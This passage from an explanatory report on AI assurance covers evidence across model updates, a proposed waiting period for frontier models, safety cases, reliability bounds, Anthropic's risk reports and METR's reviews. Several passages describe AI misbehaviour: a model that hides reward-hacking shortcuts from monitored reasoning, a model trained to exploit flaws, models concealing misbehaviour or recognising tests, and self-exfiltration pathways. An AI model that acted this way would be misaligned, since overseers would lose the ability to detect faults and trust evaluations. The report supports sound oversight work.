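If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer looking only at the wording would have concluded that the problem had more than halved. If advancing to the next stage had required few such remarks, the model would have passed more easily at the end of the run than at the beginning.

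This was one small training run that did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The cause is fairly clear, though, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning. Google cites this case as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. More generally, when deciding whether to continue, developers should rely partly on something that training has not rewarded or punished, such as a separate inspection of the finished work.

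Sometimes the right measurement doesn't exist when a model is released. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures this ability came later.

### Which evidence survives an update?

Companies often replace an agent's language model every few months, which can be before the agent finishes its stages. Some of the evidence about the old agent remains valid.

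| Evidence | After the shop changes the language model |
|---|---|
| Proof that unapproved refunds stay within £200 per order | Still valid, because it covers any action that a model could propose |
| Tests of the payment software | Still valid for the kinds of request that the shop tried, but the new model may send others |
| Test complaints and graders | Reusable, though the graders may miss new kinds of failure |
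| The old agent's failure-free record | No longer a bound on the failure rate, but a reason for some initial confidence |

The shop has to judge how much the old model's record should count for the new one. If it counts 30,000 clean conversations with the old model as 3,000 with the new one, it needs 27,000 more clean conversations with the new model to claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000.

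The size of an update is a poor guide to how much retesting it needs, because a little extra training can affect behaviour well beyond the tasks involved. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on tasks in which it exploited flaws and did only minor harm. Its success rate at exploiting flaws then rose from 28% to 78% on other tasks, where doing so meant causing serious harm. A company that retested only the minor tasks would have missed this change. The tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller.

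The shop can save some work by giving both models the same recorded complaints. If they make the same decision in 9,800 cases out of 10,000, and people have already judged the old model's decisions, people need to judge only the other 200. This comparison covers only single decisions, since in a long conversation one different reply can change what the customer says next. The shop should then release the new model to a few users first and keep the old one ready in case it has to switch back.

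### A wait before the next model

Updates matter even more when AI models help to build their successors, because an unnoticed fault in one model could influence the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. He wants to prevent models from building their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

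The wait would add a stage between training a model and giving it one of its most consequential jobs. Amodei also wants companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. He wants outside evaluators to work within the companies and the government to have the power to block dangerous training. Rules about internal use could apply to a system like OpenAI's prototype. He opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

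Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it has also delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Many critics think the plan is too weak. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable. Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The six-week training delay adds only two or three days. These estimates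 come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Lifland still calls the wait a promising idea but wants it to be longer. The mathematician Olle Häggström is more critical, calling the 14-day promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it" in the subtitle of *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

A delay is useful partly because evaluators can use the time to look for problems. Sixty days is long enough to run millions of simulated tasks, but it may be too short to find some failures, since Anthropic took about three months to find the first of its break-ins. The length of the wait matters less than what evaluators must establish before it ends. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders say laboratories should prove their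 safety measures before they build smarter systems. Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment is ready for this and prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions the plan's underlying assumption that competent work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but says that Amodei asserts the rest more than he argues for it. If a much more capable model's first failure could do irreversible harm, waiting would help only if tests during that time could reveal the danger without causing that harm.

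Other critics think the plan goes too far. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called it regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Fortune (2026) reports that in August he had already argued that an approval agency would create long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. The lead matters more for the longer slowdown Lifland wants, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

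## How can proof and testing be combined in one safety argument?

Before a general release, the refund shop might have a proof about its £200 cap, a record of test conversations and the results of a small trial with real customers. To decide whether this evidence justifies the release, it needs an assurance case (also called a safety case), which is a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions.

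Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare and high-rise building safety have since adopted them. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the usual parts:

- a claim is a statement about the system, such as "The train is safe";
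- evidence is a set of established facts that bear on a claim;
- an argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, supports a larger claim;
- a side claim is an assumption or extra justification that the argument needs;
- a defeater is a recorded doubt about any of these.

Developers sometimes leave out the argument that connects their evidence to their safety claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for putting evidence directly under the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Even if a model fails a set of hacking tests, somebody still has to explain why it couldn't carry out an attack unlike those in the tests.

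### A case for the refund agent

The shop's main claim might be that the agent will cause no serious harm in its first year of serving all customers. Three smaller claims could support it.

| Topic | Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Unapproved refunds recorded for one order never exceed £200 | Proof about the program that checks refunds | Nothing else can change the record | Restoring an old backup could reset the totals |
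| Payments | Each recorded refund reaches the customer once, in the right amount | Tests on a copy of the payment software | The copy behaves like the real system | The supplier may update the software |
| Other harms | The agent does no serious harm of any other kind | Release to 1% of customers, while staff read every complaint and a sample of conversations | Harm becomes visible during the trial | Some harms may be too rare or too slow |

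The proof covers only what the program records, so the payment tests check whether those records match the money actually paid. If the proof is correct and the records match the payments, no customer receives more than £200 for an order without a manager's approval. The argument about other harms is weaker, because a trial can't rule out harms that had no chance to occur during it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, require evidence that can distinguish a claim from its opposite. Suppose the network repeats one request in 100,000, and the payment system wrongly pays both copies. A test of 3,000 ordinary requests would have a 97% chance of showing no double payment, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the system pays each request only once. If the testers send every request twice, they will find the fault immediately.

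Bloomfield and Rushby also want developers to search for defeaters and record them, because people tend to notice evidence for what they already believe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists personal bias as a separate source of doubt, along with unaddressed hazards.

The backup problem in the table is a defeater for the cap claim. If an engineer restores yesterday's data, the program may lose its record of today's refunds and allow another £200. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the cap claim and every claim that depends on it are unsupported until the shop resolves this doubt. The shop can try restoring a backup on a test system. If the totals survive, the doubt is resolved; otherwise, the shop has to change the program, for example by rebuilding the totals from the payment history.

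Some doubts, such as those about rare harms, will remain after any trial. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that in Assurance 2.0, somebody must explicitly accept these doubts. The paper also describes a simple score, x|y, which means that developers have resolved x of y doubts. At 12|13, the one unresolved doubt may matter more than the other twelve, even though the case looks nearly complete. A team could also raise its score to 22|23 by adding ten trivial doubts and resolving them.

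### Adding up the doubts

Suppose serious harm occurs during the year. Then at least one of three things must be true: the agent broke its specification although the environment model was right, the environment model was wrong, or the specification left out the harm. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

P(harm) ≤ P(proved residual risk) + P(wrong environment model) + P(omitted harm).

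If the proof leaves a risk of one in a million, and the shop puts the other two chances at 1% and 2%, the total is

0.000001 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.030001,

or about 3%. A proof a thousand times stronger would reduce this to 3.0000001%. Better tests of the payment system that halved the doubt about the environment model would reduce it to 2.5%.

The rule doesn't require the three to be independent. If one misunderstanding made both the shop's model and its specification wrong, the sum would count it twice, and the bound would be higher than necessary but still valid. The list does have to be complete, so if the shop also doubts the proof checker, it has to add a fourth term.

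The bound is pessimistic because it counts every wrong model and every omission as harmful. If the shop believes that an error in its payment model would cause serious harm only one time in ten, that term falls from 1% to 0.1%. The shop can make such harm less likely without improving the model, for example by limiting how much money can leave its account in one day.

Doubts also accumulate in long arguments. If a safety case depends on 20 claims, and its developers are 99% sure of each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. If the claims were independent, it would still be about 18%.

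The 1% and 2% are judgements, and a team that wants to release its agent can easily choose lower ones. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence measures to create an "illusion of rigor". The calculation is most useful for finding the largest doubt, which often stays the same even when reasonable people disagree about the exact figures. It is much weaker evidence that the total is 3%.

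### A tested system with a backup that may be perfect

Multiplying probabilities would give much smaller numbers than adding them. If two systems each fail in one case in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail together in one case in a million. But suppose 1% of cases are difficult, and each system fails on 10% of the difficult cases and on no others. Each still fails once in 1,000 cases, yet both fail together in

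0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

of them, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times as often as multiplication suggests.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, identified a case where multiplication is valid. The idea came from work in the early 1990s on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. It was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults at all.

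For the backup, Littlewood and Rushby therefore don't ask how often it fails. They ask how likely it is to be imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one possible situation. Let p(A) be the probability that the main system fails on a random demand, and p(B) the probability that the backup is imperfect. The combination can fail only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does, which gives

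P(both fail) ≤ p(A) × p(B).

The two probabilities can be multiplied because the backup's design is either perfect or not, whatever the demand. A difficult demand makes the main system more likely to fail but doesn't make the backup's design any worse. If p(A) is 1 in 1,000 and p(B) is 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000.

Several conditions have to hold:

- either system can make the situation safe without the other;
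- the two share as little equipment and software as possible;
- the tests behind p(A) match real use, and their grader is correct;
- "perfect" means that the backup will never have a dangerous failure in real use;
- any doubt that affects both systems is counted separately.

A valid proof is therefore evidence that the backup is perfect, but it isn't conclusive, because the specification may be wrong. A single failed test would disprove perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers must then replace the backup entirely.

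The last condition is the hardest to meet. If the main system fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, an assessor has reason to suspect the backup too. In a later paper on such pairs of systems, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to this dependence between an assessor's beliefs about the two. The 2012 paper puts all such shared doubts into a separate probability, C, and uses

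P(both fail) ≤ C + p(A) × p(B).

Littlewood and Rushby suggest setting C at 1 in 100,000, which is also the limit British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about shared faults. They consider 1 in 10,000 a realistic value of p(A) to establish by testing. With p(B) at 1 in 100, the bound is 1.1 in 100,000. Cutting p(B) to 1 in 1,000 would lower it only to 1.01 in 100,000, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from C.

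The shop can apply this to refunds above the cap, which its language model should not request and the verified program should block. Suppose 3,000 varied test complaints lead to no such request, so the shop uses 1 in 1,000 as the language model's failure rate, and it is 99% sure that the program is perfect. Multiplying 1 in 1,000 by the remaining 1% doubt gives 1 in 100,000 complaints. A payment system that reads pence as pounds would defeat both safeguards, so doubt about the payment system belongs in C. The formula also doesn't cover written promises, which the program can't block.

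### How aviation and self-driving standards divide the work

Aviation already has rules for replacing tests with proofs. DO-178C, a 2011 software standard that American and European regulators accept, sorts aircraft software into five levels by how much harm its failure could cause. At the strictest level, engineers must base their tests on the requirements and show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "pay if the refund is within the cap or a manager has approved it", they would need one test where neither condition is true, one where only the first is true, and one where only the second is true.

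DO-333, a supplement to the aviation software standard DO-178C, lets engineers use formal proofs instead of some reviews and tests. They must explain why the method is sound and state its assumptions. They must still run tests on the type of computer that the aircraft will carry, because a proof about the software doesn't show that it works properly with the hardware.

This division of work suits software whose requirements people can write down in advance. Nobody can list every situation a self-driving car will meet, so the standards for these cars deal more with what developers don't know. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers harm from a car in which nothing is broken, such as when a camera works as designed but misses a pedestrian in low sunlight. The standard classifies situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers redesign the car to handle the known hazards,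 then use simulations and road tests to look for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle. It lists subjects the case must address but sets no required number of test miles. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim remains true after release. As an indicator, the shop could count payments on its bank statement that match no recorded refund. One such payment would contradict the payment claim, even if no customer complained.

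The shop could therefore treat its refund program much like aircraft software and its conversations more like driving in traffic.

### Published cases for frontier AI

The most detailed public safety cases for advanced AI come from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people and produced 60 pages about nine ways such a catastrophe could begin.

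The evidence comes from observation and experiment. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on experience with earlier models, the behaviour that training rewards, and tests of current models' behaviour. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) found this kind of evidence much more reassuring about long schemes than about single harmful actions. This is plausible because a long scheme gives monitors many chances to notice it.

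Anthropic's risk estimates have risen. In April 2026, its *Alignment Risk Update* rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. In August, the company raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a blog post about the August report, Anthropic calculates expected harm by adding separate terms, as the shop did. One term covers eight listed pathways, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. Another covers unlisted pathways, and a third covers misalignment that someone created deliberately. The post calls the argument about unlisted pathways "unsatisfying" because it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried hard to think of others. The shop has the same problem with its 2%, and a longer list wouldn't solve it in either case.

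The August report also contains chains of claims. For some threats, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that many attempts would happen where monitors could see them, that the monitors would detect at least one, and that staff would then prevent serious harm. If each of these four claims had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chain would have a 34% chance of failing.

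Many of the other claims share the assumption that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding misbehaviour from Anthropic's checks. If that is false, clean results from several kinds of test become unreliable together. This doubt would belong in C in Littlewood and Rushby's formula, and more tests of the same kind would do little to reduce it.

### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed several of these reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places.

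METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%, so the survey couldn't distinguish a very low risk from a serious one.

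Five employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been judging a different threshold or had changed their minds, although one never directly answered the question again. METR saw no sign of strong pressure but noted that contacting only the people with worrying answers could bias the result.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Its reasons included its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The conclusion was therefore probably right, but part of the evidence for it didn't exist when Anthropic released the model.

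An assumption in a published case can also turn out to be false. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in August and downgraded its February assessment. A safety performance indicator that counted unfiltered conversations could have exposed the problem within days.

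### Are safety cases written to persuade?

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that serve only to justify a decision somebody has already made. They think safety cases for frontier AI risk this by concentrating on release. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. An AI developer who starts the case after training can describe the finished model but can no longer easily choose a safer design.

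The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse. He would rather developers concentrate on gathering evidence. A person whose task is to show that a model is safe has a reason to stop looking for problems once the argument sounds convincing. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

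Anthropic's reports give some support to both sides. A company that wanted only to persuade would be unlikely to disclose that it had failed to run its filters, raise its risk rating or release critical reviews. But Anthropic chose the claims and most of the evidence, and the terms of the review of automated research allowed it to veto METR's publication. It didn't use the veto, and METR wants to limit such control to removing sensitive information. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that the trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

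One remedy is for someone other than the developer to write the case. METR piloted this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. METR still depended on the four companies to take part.

### What regulators can demand

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test the models, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself and request access to it, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, it can fine developers who refuse these requests up to 3% of worldwide turnover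 or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. Developers who sign the Act's voluntary code of practice also agree to explain why they consider a model's remaining risks acceptable and what would make that explanation invalid, although the Act doesn't require an assurance case by name.

The United States relies more on voluntary promises. An executive order from June 2026 invites developers to submit models for government testing but rules out mandatory approval, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. In September, the heads of leading AI companies accepted voluntary standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors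 by 31 December, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. That agreement is not binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

California, New York and Illinois have gone further, passing laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws.

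Three bills in Congress would give the federal government the power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain how they differ:

- the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards;
- the MONITOR Act would require approval before a release and rely on independent organisations for the testing;
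- the revised FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations but would set no binding federal safety standards.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) covers risks of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. This is the official text from July, which Trahan has since revised. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version would have required large developers to publish a safety framework and have an independent audit every year.

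### Which evidence supports which claim

Audits and approvals are useful only if the evidence can support the claim. The table lists suitable evidence for the main types of claim and a doubt that each case should record.

| Type of claim | Evidence that can support it | Doubt to record |
|---|---|---|
| No action can break a precise rule | Proof about a small program that every action must pass through | The agent may have another way to act |
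| The specification matches what people want | People's judgements of examples, and review by somebody who didn't write it | Nobody may have thought of the harmful case |
| The environment behaves as the model describes | Tests that deliberately cause faults, then monitoring in use | Suppliers may change the system |
| Failures are rarer than a stated rate | Many independent tests drawn from the operational profile | Users may change, or the grader may miss failures |
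| The agent lacks a dangerous ability | Determined attempts by experts to bring out the ability | Better tools may reveal it, or the agent may be hiding it |
| The agent behaves as well in use as in tests | Replays of real conversations, compared with behaviour after release | The agent may recognise the tests |
| Unlisted harms are rare and recoverable | Limited release, incident reports and open-ended searches | Harm may be slow, hidden or irreversible |
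| A backup makes a serious failure very unlikely | Tests of the main system and a proof of a simple, separate backup | One mistake may affect both |
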